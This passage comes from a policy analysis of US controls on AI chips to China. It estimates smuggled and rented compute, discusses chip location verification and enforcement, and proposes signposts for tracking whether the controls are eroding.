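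The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents on the export side, and no court has ruled that either set of chips reached China. If a trial showed that most of the Supermicro servers had stayed outside China, Epoch AI would have to lower its estimate considerably. The two cases also show that a few buyers can move more chips than all the small dealers in the prosecutions above, so one undetected network of that size would raise the total about as much.

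CNAS, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk reached broadly similar totals, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch AI took parts of its vendor model from CNAS. All three rely on much the same press reports.

### What customs records show

Trade statistics offer more independent evidence. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

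Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, often for innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, while exporters do not. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The most important difference is how countries identify their trading partners. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a company ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. That is why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Many of those servers contain no restricted chips.

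Freight and timing cannot explain the Malaysian gap. Even if shipping added 10% to the value of recorded exports, it would account for only $60 million of the $3.2 billion difference. Indirect shipping could explain more, because a server made in Malaysia and sent through Singapore might appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. But smuggling would produce the same mismatch, because smugglers have to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials, who work with American investigators, and have had less reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

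The price of the servers that China imports from Malaysia and Indonesia makes it unlikely that this is a trade in ordinary office and web servers. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of these imports by the number of servers and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They argue that only AI servers sell for around $400,000, and ordinary servers cost far less. The average jumped in 2026 and is now above the American one. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade's value in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. The average price does not show who owns the servers or whether some shipments were lawful.

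Nanos and colleagues believe that more chips reach China by re-export from the United States than from any other country, including Malaysia. Three of the four American prosecutions above concern small American exporters, which is consistent with that view, but US prosecutors are also more likely to catch people operating in the United States.

### The estimates in one unit

SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. How much computing power that represents depends on the type of chip. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million of them. A B200 draws about 1.8 kilowatts but does the work of roughly 2.3 H100s, so the same power would supply the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s.

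The $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would correspond to between 140,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents at prices implied by Epoch AI's figures. Those prices are about $18,000 per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case and about $23,000 for resale in China during 2025.

| Estimate | What it covers | Median H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
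| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, trade gap | Malaysia only, 2024–25 | | About 140,000–180,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Probably includes 2026 | | 1.2–1.9 million or more |

The last two rows use the conversions above, so they are rougher than the rest. The CNAS figure is lower in H100-equivalents than in chips because CNAS assumed about a third of the chips were older A100s.

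The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. If smuggling had continued at that rate, the cumulative total would have reached about 1.1 million by the end of November 2026, close to the lower conversion of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis sells its data and has published only part of it, so outsiders can check its trade figures but not its gigawatt estimate.

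The Malaysian gap may include some of the same servers as Epoch AI's total, so the two cannot be added. The gap equals about a quarter of that total, a plausible share for one route. Together, the evidence makes a figure below about 200,000 through 2025 hard to defend, but it does not show whether the true figure is nearer 500,000 or 1.5 million.

### What enforcement can do

CNAS put the BIS budget at $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. Smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on the controls on Russia and on AI chips. The White House asked for $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, and Congress approved about $235 million. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and they have to inspect buyers of every kind of controlled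 American product.

The government can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and criminal convictions carry up to 20 years in prison. CNAS calculated that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have brought a fine above $200 million. But a fine deters smugglers only if they expect to pay it. Epoch AI thinks diverted chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so $100 million of servers would bring a profit of $50 million to $100 million. The maximum civil fine would be $200 million, so the expected fine would exceed the profit only if the chance of paying it were above 25% at the lower resale price or 50% at the higher one.

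Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25%, and that includes cases that only journalists uncovered. The chance of paying a fine is therefore lower, and a shell company can close before anyone collects. Prison is a stronger deterrent for people in the United States or in countries that would extradite them, but not for a dealer in Shenzhen who isn't breaking Chinese law.

CNAS recommended making BIS less reliant on chance. BIS could require companies to report to it every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip, so that investigators would know where each chip should be. Congress could also reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for fraud. Rewards suit cases like Supermicro's, in which employees may be the only people outside the scheme who can see it. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five countries, which lets BIS question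 buyers there before the chips leave.

### Location checks built into chips

If a chip's location could be verified remotely, many of these inspections would be unnecessary. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Johor in Malaysia, so a chip in China could not answer a server in Johor that quickly. Its owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look further away.

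Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional for customers when it was released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A smuggler could therefore decline to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

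The requirement addresses the cloud route that Megaspeed is suspected of using. It does less to stop shell companies that buy from resellers, because they do not present themselves as cloud providers. It is also unclear what would happen when a chip stopped responding. A smuggler can disconnect a server from the internet, and the lost connection is useful evidence only if someone investigates it and refuses that customer further sales.

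The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. Congress had not passed it by 5 December 2026, when supporters were trying to attach several chip measures to the annual defence bill. CNAS argued that BIS could already require periodic proof of location as a condition of export licences, without waiting for legislation.

The main technical objection is security. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that some legislators wanted to be able to disable chips remotely as well as locate them, and that Nvidia opposed this, arguing that hackers could exploit any such feature. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". That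 is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but a much weaker one against a location check that the owner knows about and runs. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that it accepts the distinction.

Commercial and diplomatic objections are harder to answer. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors, and these concerns give them another reason to steer companies towards Huawei. That matters little for chips the United States already bans, but it matters more for the H200 and other chips it wants China to buy. Customers in the Gulf or Europe may also dislike owning hardware that sends information to an American company. New requirements will not affect chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install tracking software.

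### How to tell whether smuggling is shrinking

Fewer prosecutions would be poor evidence that smuggling had declined. Cases take a long time to become public, as with the Supermicro servers of spring 2025, and a drop could equally mean that BIS had fewer investigators, just as a rise could mean better detection.

Prices respond faster but can mislead. H200 server prices on China's unofficial market tripled in the year to October 2026, which could mean that smugglers delivered fewer servers or that buyers wanted more. Comparing them with prices abroad is more useful. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be surprising if they were scarce in China. If they became much more expensive to rent in China than elsewhere, and online listings became fewer and smaller, the likely reason would be a fall in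 supply.

Customs data could show a decline in smuggling if the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records closed and the average price of imported servers fell. Analysts would have to add up the figures for all transit countries, since smugglers who leave Malaysia may move to another one. They would also have to allow for Beijing's new limits on imports of Nvidia's H200, which may have led importers to hide shipments from Chinese customs too. China's recorded imports could then fall while smuggling continued.

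Regular audits of chips after sale would be the most direct measure of diversion. If inspectors chose 1,000 chips at random from export records and could not find 20 of them, about 2% of exported chips would be missing, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Repeating the audit each year would show a trend without a guess about the detection rate. Fleet Intelligence could supply much of the data, but only if BIS could see which chips had stopped reporting and the sample included customers who had not installed the software.

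Smuggling grew after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times found that dealers then moved more than $1 billion of chips into China in about three months. Legal H200 sales should reduce demand for smuggled chips of that generation if Beijing allows companies to import them. They will do less to reduce demand for smuggled Blackwells, which the United States still bars from China and which the newspaper found Chinese buyers wanted most.

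## How far the four instruments would weaken together

Chinese companies get AI computing power in four ways: they buy Chinese-made chips, import the foreign chips that American rules allow, smuggle in others, and rent chips in data centres abroad. If one American instrument failed, the damage would depend on how large a source it had been restricting and whether buyers had already found what they needed elsewhere.

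### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimated each source in H100-equivalents, mostly as of the end of 2025, and added them up:

domestic 904,000 + lawful imports 460,000 + smuggled 452,000 + rented 1,026,000 ≈ 2.8 million

The estimate's 90% range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Lawful imports are the most certain part, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Most of the uncertainty comes from renting and smuggling.

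The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, so ChinaTalk's total gives China about 14%. But Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The gap is mostly a matter of what each figure includes, which becomes clear when ChinaTalk's components go in one at a time:

| What the total includes | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips and lawful imports | 1.16 million | 6% |
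| Plus chips from other Chinese designers | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus rented chips abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's 5% estimate covered only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and left out smuggled ones, so it corresponds to the top row. Epoch AI later added smuggled chips to its Chinese figures, on 30 April 2026. With its median estimate for smuggling included, about 9% of the world's AI compute is inside China, and Chinese companies use another 5% from abroad.

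An official Chinese statistic supports the estimate for chips inside the country. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported that China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second. Chinese statistics usually measure AI computing power in 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops of those, so the figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million is only 13% higher.

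Wu Hequan, a Chinese academician, put China's share of global computing capacity much higher, at 21%, and the US share at 46%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). These figures probably cover all computing, including ordinary servers, which makes them a poor guide to AI chips.

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate also came to 2.8 million, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the total depends heavily on an assumed percentage. ChinaTalk calculated that running AI models for users would keep 237,000 H100s busy, raised this to 431,000 to allow for idle time in those clusters, and added 128,000 for training. It then assumed that the sum was 20% of all the chips China had. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The method also seems to allow for idle chips twice. Without the first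 allowance, the total at 20% would be only about 1.8 million.

China's stock has grown since then. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in October 2026 that it would reach 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from a Russian trade site, reported that about 65% of the 2027 total would be American-designed chips. China's share of the world total has probably still fallen. Nvidia alone was due to make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the world stock should be at least 43 million by the end of the year, and China's 4.6 million would be less than 11% of that.

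### Closing one source raises demand for the others

Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so a buyer who loses one source looks for another. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) put Chinese companies' own supply in 2026 at about 3.5 million chips, including a million made overseas, and demand at more than 5 million.

The H20 ban of April 2025 is the clearest test. Before the ban, Chinese companies had bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s in roughly five quarters, or about 45,000 a quarter. Epoch AI estimated that dealers sold about 44,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips during the three months of the ban. The match is partly coincidence, since some of those chips would have arrived without the ban. Demand on the unofficial market seemed to ease once Washington allowed the H20 again in July, but Epoch AI could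 not tell whether it recovered after Beijing restricted H20 imports.

Controls on sales also pushed Chinese companies towards renting. In August 2026 Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*, described a common compromise called "train abroad, infer at home", in which companies train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and run them on weaker chips in China. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. ChinaTalk had doubted that companies could use distant rented chips for large training runs, but the *Caijing* article suggests that training is their main use. Renting was still growing in the autumn, when China Money Network reported that Tencent had agreed to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If these are all B300s,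 they amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented compute.

Chinese chipmakers took over part of Nvidia's lawful trade. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of figures from the research company IDC, reported that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%. Nvidia therefore shipped about 530,000 fewer units and Huawei about 260,000 more. Other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon, accounted for most of a further increase of 190,000. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) reported that two smaller designers, Moore Threads and Hygon, also expect to benefit. IDC counts units, not computing power, so these figures don't show how much of the lost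 computing power the Chinese chips replaced.

Early reports after the November 2026 rule on remote access suggest that domestic and smuggled chips are far from fully replacing those rented abroad. The Chinese developer Zhipu has had trouble finishing GLM-5.5, a model due that month, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of foreign press reports. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's support, which makes large clusters harder to maintain, and Huawei's chips are harder to train on.

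IFP forecast that China's rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, the largest single part of the country's compute growth. If the November rule held renting at 1 million, China would end 2027 with a total of 7 million instead of 8.8 million. If Chinese companies replaced half of the loss from other sources, the total would be 7.9 million. In either case, China would still have over 50% more compute than a year earlier.

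### What each shock would break

Five developments could undermine the premise: Chinese factories making good chips in quantity, smuggling continuing at scale, allies refusing to cooperate, Washington reversing its policy, or the capability lead vanishing. Each would affect the four instruments differently.

| Shock | Chip export controls | Limits on chipmaking tools | Cloud oversight | Strategies that rely on a lead |
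|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale domestic chips | Lost: the limit on China's total compute. Kept: denial of the newest Nvidia chips. | Lost: the main purpose. Kept: higher costs, until China replaces the tools too. | Lost: power over Chinese developers. Kept: oversight of other customers. | Lost: much of the compute advantage. Kept: any methods that stay secret. |
| Persistent smuggling | Lost: part of the limit on total compute. Kept: higher prices and less reliable supply. | Lost: little, though smuggled memory helps Huawei. Kept: the limit on Chinese factories. | Lost: customers who own smuggled chips. Kept: sight of large rentals. | Lost: a month or two. Kept: most of the lead. |
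| Allied refusal | Lost: help with inspections abroad. Kept: US legal reach over chips made in Taiwan. | Lost: Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Kept: those on American tools and parts. | Lost: checks on foreign data centres. Kept: authority over US providers. | Lost: more time each year as Chinese factories expand. Kept: the present lead at first. |
| US reversal | Lost: the controls themselves. Kept: the legal power to restore them. | Lost: American restrictions. Kept: the Dutch ban on EUV sales. | Lost: the threat of refusal. Kept: reporting, if licences require it. | Lost: more with each shipment. Kept: the advantage in chips already installed. |
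| Vanishing capability lead | Lost: the hope of preventing strong Chinese models. Kept: limits on how widely China can run them. | Lost: nothing directly. Kept: the limit on future chip output. | Lost: much of the value of cutting off training. Kept: knowledge of who uses large clusters. | Lost: time for safety work or bargaining. Kept: greater capacity to deploy. |

Large-scale Chinese production would weaken all four instruments, because each works by withholding something that Chinese companies would no longer need. It would weaken cloud oversight most, since a cloud provider has no power over a developer that runs its own Huawei chips. The damage would come slowly. Epoch AI expects that Huawei will not close the gap with Nvidia this decade, even if it and China's memory makers meet their targets.

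Persistent chip smuggling does much less damage to the tool controls than to the chip controls. A Chinese company that smuggles in 10,000 B200s can train a model on them, but the chips do not help SMIC produce more of its own. The tool controls would therefore become more important as the chip controls weakened.

A reversal in Washington would weaken the chip and rental controls at the same time, because BIS runs both and answers to the president. The tool controls are somewhat protected because the Dutch government made its own decision to ban EUV sales. But allowing advanced chip sales to China would also weaken Washington's case for stricter Dutch rules.

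Analysts disagree most about what would remain if the United States lost its capability lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America would keep its main advantage, a much larger total stock of chips. The prediction was premature, since American government testers still measured a gap of about eight months in 2026. But the argument does not depend on the prediction, because a country with six times the compute can run far more copies of an equally good model.

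Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divided the AI industry into eight layers and judged that several already did not fit the premise. They rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, level with China in models, behind it in energy, and facing Chinese dominance in critical raw materials. On these ratings, the capability lead has already gone while control of chips and chipmaking tools holds, which is a good reason to consider partial failure as well as total success or total failure.

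### Independent failures and a common cause

Policymakers can take comfort from having four instruments, since it seems unlikely that all of them would fail. How unlikely depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

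That is about one chance in 625. Now suppose that most of each instrument's risk comes from a shared premise, which has a 15% chance of failing and takes all four down when it does. The chance of losing all four is then about 15%, more than 90 times higher, although each instrument alone is as reliable as before. (To keep each instrument's total risk at 20%, its separate risk must fall to about 6%, and the chance of four separate failures together is too small to matter.)

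| | Independent failures | Shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given instrument fails | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 59% | 33% |
| Chance that all four fail | 0.16% | 15% |
| Chance that the other three fail if one does | 0.8% | 75% |

The expected number of failures is 0.8 whether the instruments fail independently or share a premise. A shared premise makes failure rarer but much worse when it happens, because several instruments tend to fail together. The collapse of cloud oversight would then be a strong warning about tool controls, whereas it would be no reason to worry about them if failures were independent.

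The 20% and 15% are made up, and nobody has measured either. The conclusion holds under large changes to them, since even a 5% chance of a shared failure would make the loss of all four about 30 times as likely as it is with independent failures. There may also be several common causes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) lists America's ability to stop rivals from free-riding on its innovation as one of the assumptions behind US policy. If that assumption failed, through distillation or the theft of a model, the lead would shrink even if every hardware control held.

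The model's most important omission is partial failure. It treats an instrument as either working or broken, but the shocks in the table mostly make an instrument less effective. The model also leaves out time and the possibility that governments would strengthen one instrument when another fails. It leaves out substitution too, which can overload a working instrument when a neighbouring one fails. For example, investigators who can handle today's smuggling might not cope if every Chinese company that lost its rented chips turned to smugglers.

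Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give a better picture of partial failure. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chipmaking:

| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing, with Chinese companies renting from US cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
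| Strict enforcement on renting and smuggling, and no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking succeeded, the American compute advantage under strict enforcement would fall from 17 times to 5, a cut of about 71%. The lead in months would shrink less, by 43%, because it depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, and ln 5 is 57% of ln 17. With shared methods and the growth rates used earlier, the lead would fall from about 14 months to about 8.

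In the scenarios, strict enforcement makes the American advantage 3.4 times as large if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. Controls on finished chips and renting therefore have about twice the effect when the tool controls work. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts of influence within the White House keep Washington from committing to either.

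### The case that erosion is gradual

Defenders of the controls can accept all of this and still think the four instruments are unlikely to collapse together. Chips accumulate over years, so no single leak changes the ratio of US to Chinese compute very quickly. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and smuggled chips are 22% of China's total, as IFP estimated, then doubling the smuggled stock would cut the ratio from 10 to about 8. By the same formula, that would shorten the lead by one to two months. Epoch AI similarly judged that smuggling was unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to change the balance significantly.

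The gap is also wide between single sites, which limits the size of one training run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the buildings could use, which Cottier and Bye worked out from satellite images of the cooling equipment on the roofs. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times that capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

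A lack of money would slow China's efforts to catch up even without the controls. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This constraint is loosening, however. China Money Network reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could more than double their combined capital spending to about $104 billion in 2026.

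The instruments can reinforce each other as well as fail together. Tool controls keep Huawei's output low, which keeps Chinese developers dependent on foreign chips. Restricting their access to those chips through cloud oversight therefore has more effect.

This convincingly answers the idea that the premise will fail all at once through chipmaking or smuggling, but it is less convincing for political decisions. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong equal about 13% of IFP's estimate of China's total compute for the end of 2026, and Beijing could let them in with one decision. The lead in models can also disappear faster than the lead in chips, since a thief who copied a leading model's files would gain years of work in a day. IFP's figures suggest that the hardware advantage is already a weak guide to the lead in models. IFP estimated that the United States had about 16 times as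 much training compute as China. It put Chinese models only 6.5 months behind, although the formula predicts 13 months even when methods are shared, and it considers distillation one of the main reasons for the difference.

### When a small supply is enough

These ratios matter only for uses that need a great deal of compute. Some military and dangerous uses do not, and for those a tenfold gap may offer no protection. ChinaTalk estimated the combined demand from government surveillance, industrial systems and military-related AI at only about 45,000 H100-equivalents. That is under 2% of its estimate of China's total demand, and a tenth of its estimate for smuggled chips. Enforcement that stopped nine out of ten smuggled chips would still leave enough for all those uses, even if China had no other source.

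Training is within reach as well. In theory, 45,000 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in less than three days. Developers must run many experiments before such a run, and V3 is far behind the current frontier, but a military would need less computing power to adapt an existing model, such as one of the open models that Chinese companies publish.

If the controls are meant to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, as BIS stated in 2022, this objection is close to decisive. Preventing military access would mean stopping almost every chip, including those made in Chinese factories, and no combination of the four instruments can do that. The controls can still affect the quality of the AI the military gets. Armed forces adapt models from commercial laboratories, which need large amounts of compute, so a shortage in the commercial industry also affects the military, but later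 and less severely.

Quantity also matters for some military work, since attacking thousands of networks at once takes many more copies of a model than attacking one. ChinaTalk's least certain figure is the 45,000, partly because military AI leaves almost no public trace and partly because recognising people across 600 to 700 million cameras might need data centre chips. If the true requirement were ten times higher, it would equal all the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's estimate and about a sixth of China's total. Even then, Beijing could supply the military and the police first and leave commercial companies with the shortage.

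## Signposts: what to measure and what each reading should change

Chinese chipmaking and smuggling weaken the premise gradually, but one decision in Washington or Beijing could change it suddenly. Governments that rely on it therefore need to decide in advance which changes to watch for and how to respond to each. Military planners developed a method for this at the end of the Cold War.

### Assumption-based planning

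The US Army had made its long-range plans by extending current trends into one expected future, which works badly in very uncertain times. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report from RAND, proposed starting from an existing plan and examining what it takes for granted. The method has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
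2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts for each of them.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Ending the servicing of lithography scanners in China would be a shaping action, because it would hold down Chinese chip output. Fixing vulnerable software before Chinese models can find the flaws is a hedge, because it helps however many chips China makes and does nothing to reduce that number.

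RAND has already applied the method to a technological lead. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book expanding on the report, describes a 1987 review of proposed military doctrine. The reviewers found that the doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would stay ahead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers then stated openly how important it was to keep that lead.

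A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues give the example of planners who assume that the United States will remain the world's policeman. A single United Nations peacekeeping mission would not prove them wrong, so they would have to weigh the cases for and against until a pattern emerged. A single impressive Chinese chip or model is equally weak evidence against the premise of US control and a US lead.

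The method treats failed assumptions one at a time, because M assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations. The three claims and two conditions behind chokepoint control would give 31 combinations. Dewar and colleagues allow an exception when a combination clearly has effects of its own. The exception applies to chokepoint control, since one failure could weaken several instruments at once.

### Trigger points and sell-by dates

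*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts with triggers in a plan for managing water in the Rhine delta. A trigger is the signpost value at which planners carry out an action they chose in advance. If the signpost is the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years, the trigger might be 10 millimetres a year.

Each action also has a sell-by date, after which it no longer meets its objective. Planners need only a rough estimate of that date, such as probably 50 years and almost certainly between 40 and 60. A chip control reaches its sell-by date when Chinese factories can supply the products it restricts.

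Haasnoot and colleagues list four ways planners can respond to a trigger: defend the existing plan, correct it, exploit a new opportunity, or reassess the whole plan if its assumptions have clearly failed. Choosing the response beforehand is especially useful in AI policy, where officials have often had to react while a story was still in the news.

### Three alarms and what followed

In late August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Three weeks later Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

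The chip was real, but SMIC made it with DUV machines, so it did not show that China could replace EUV. Phone processors are also much smaller than AI processors. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors would work, but only about 35% of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 and 18% of those in the 910C would. Huawei kept using TSMC dies in its AI chips.

Raimondo was therefore right about AI chips at the time, but the phone was still a useful early sign. Huawei designed the 950 for SMIC's factories, and the first version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, about two and a half years after the phone. Dewar and colleagues valued the interval between demonstrating a technology and fielding it because it gives planners an approximate schedule. The interval will probably be longer for Chinese EUV, because SMIC made the phone chip on proven foreign machines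 and a Chinese EUV scanner would be new.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, caused more alarm. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) put the loss in the value of American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Many commentators again declared the controls a failure, and investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, but demand rose.

R1 was also poor evidence about the controls then in force. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. A new model reflects the chips its developer could get a year or two earlier. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University found R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. Later that year, NIST found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones.

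Washington had its own evidence about DeepSeek's R1 but did not use it. In Just Security, a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy recalled that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, eight months after the market fell.

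The alarm over Kimi K3 in July 2026 was shorter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the release, when K3 had taken first place in a coding contest where people vote on web pages that models build. The Decoder reported that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that its provisional score on Epoch AI's capability index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government test published about a week after the release, found K3 weak at hacking.

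### Eight signposts

Useful signposts include both leading and lagging indicators. Memory wafers are a leading indicator because they go into AI chips months later. Model scores are a lagging indicator because they reflect what earlier chip supplies made possible, but they are harder to hide than memory wafers.

Huawei's output as a share of world supply is a better signpost than its share of the Chinese market, which rises whenever Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia out. Epoch AI finds that world supply has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, Huawei could double its output in a year and its share of world supply would still fall by a fifth.

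| Signpost | Measure and source | Latest reading | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | Wafers a month that CXMT devotes to HBM (SemiAnalysis estimates, used by Epoch AI) | 5,000 at the end of 2025, with 30,000 forecast for the end of 2026 | Wafers become AI chips about five months later |
| Huawei's output | Compute made in a year, as a share of Nvidia's (Epoch AI) | Just under 4% in 2026 | Up to a year |
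| Chinese EUV | Whether a scanner has moved from a laboratory to a chip factory (press reports, intelligence, chip teardowns) | Partly built prototypes, with no production expected before 2030 | Unknown, because the work is secret |
| DUV servicing | Whether ASML needs permission to maintain scanners at advanced Chinese factories (Dutch and American rules) | No general restriction, but Congress is close to passing one | Yields fall 12 to 18 months after servicing stops |
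| Trade gap | Chinese imports of Malaysian servers, minus the exports Malaysia records (Epoch AI, from customs data) | $3.2 billion for 2024 and 2025 together | About nine months |
| Rented chips | H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use abroad (estimates by King and ChinaTalk) | 0.7 million to 1 million | No regular count |
| Capability gap | Age of the American model that the best Chinese one matches (NIST) | About eight months in April 2026 and six in July | Weeks to months after a release |
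| US licensing | Most powerful chip that BIS will consider for China (published rules) | H200 class since January 2026 | None for rules, months for deliveries |

The thresholds in the next table are original proposals. No government or research group has adopted them.

| Signpost | Proposed threshold and reason | Instruments affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 55,000 wafers a month before mid-2027, because SemiAnalysis forecasts that level for the end of the year | Tool limits, chip controls | Tighten limits on tools for stacked memory |
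| Huawei's output | 10% of Nvidia's, because Chinese chipmakers could then sustain China's present share of world compute | All four | Trade chip controls away while they have value |
| Chinese EUV | Test production in a chip factory, because volume production would still be years away | Tool limits | Seek a verified agreement with China |
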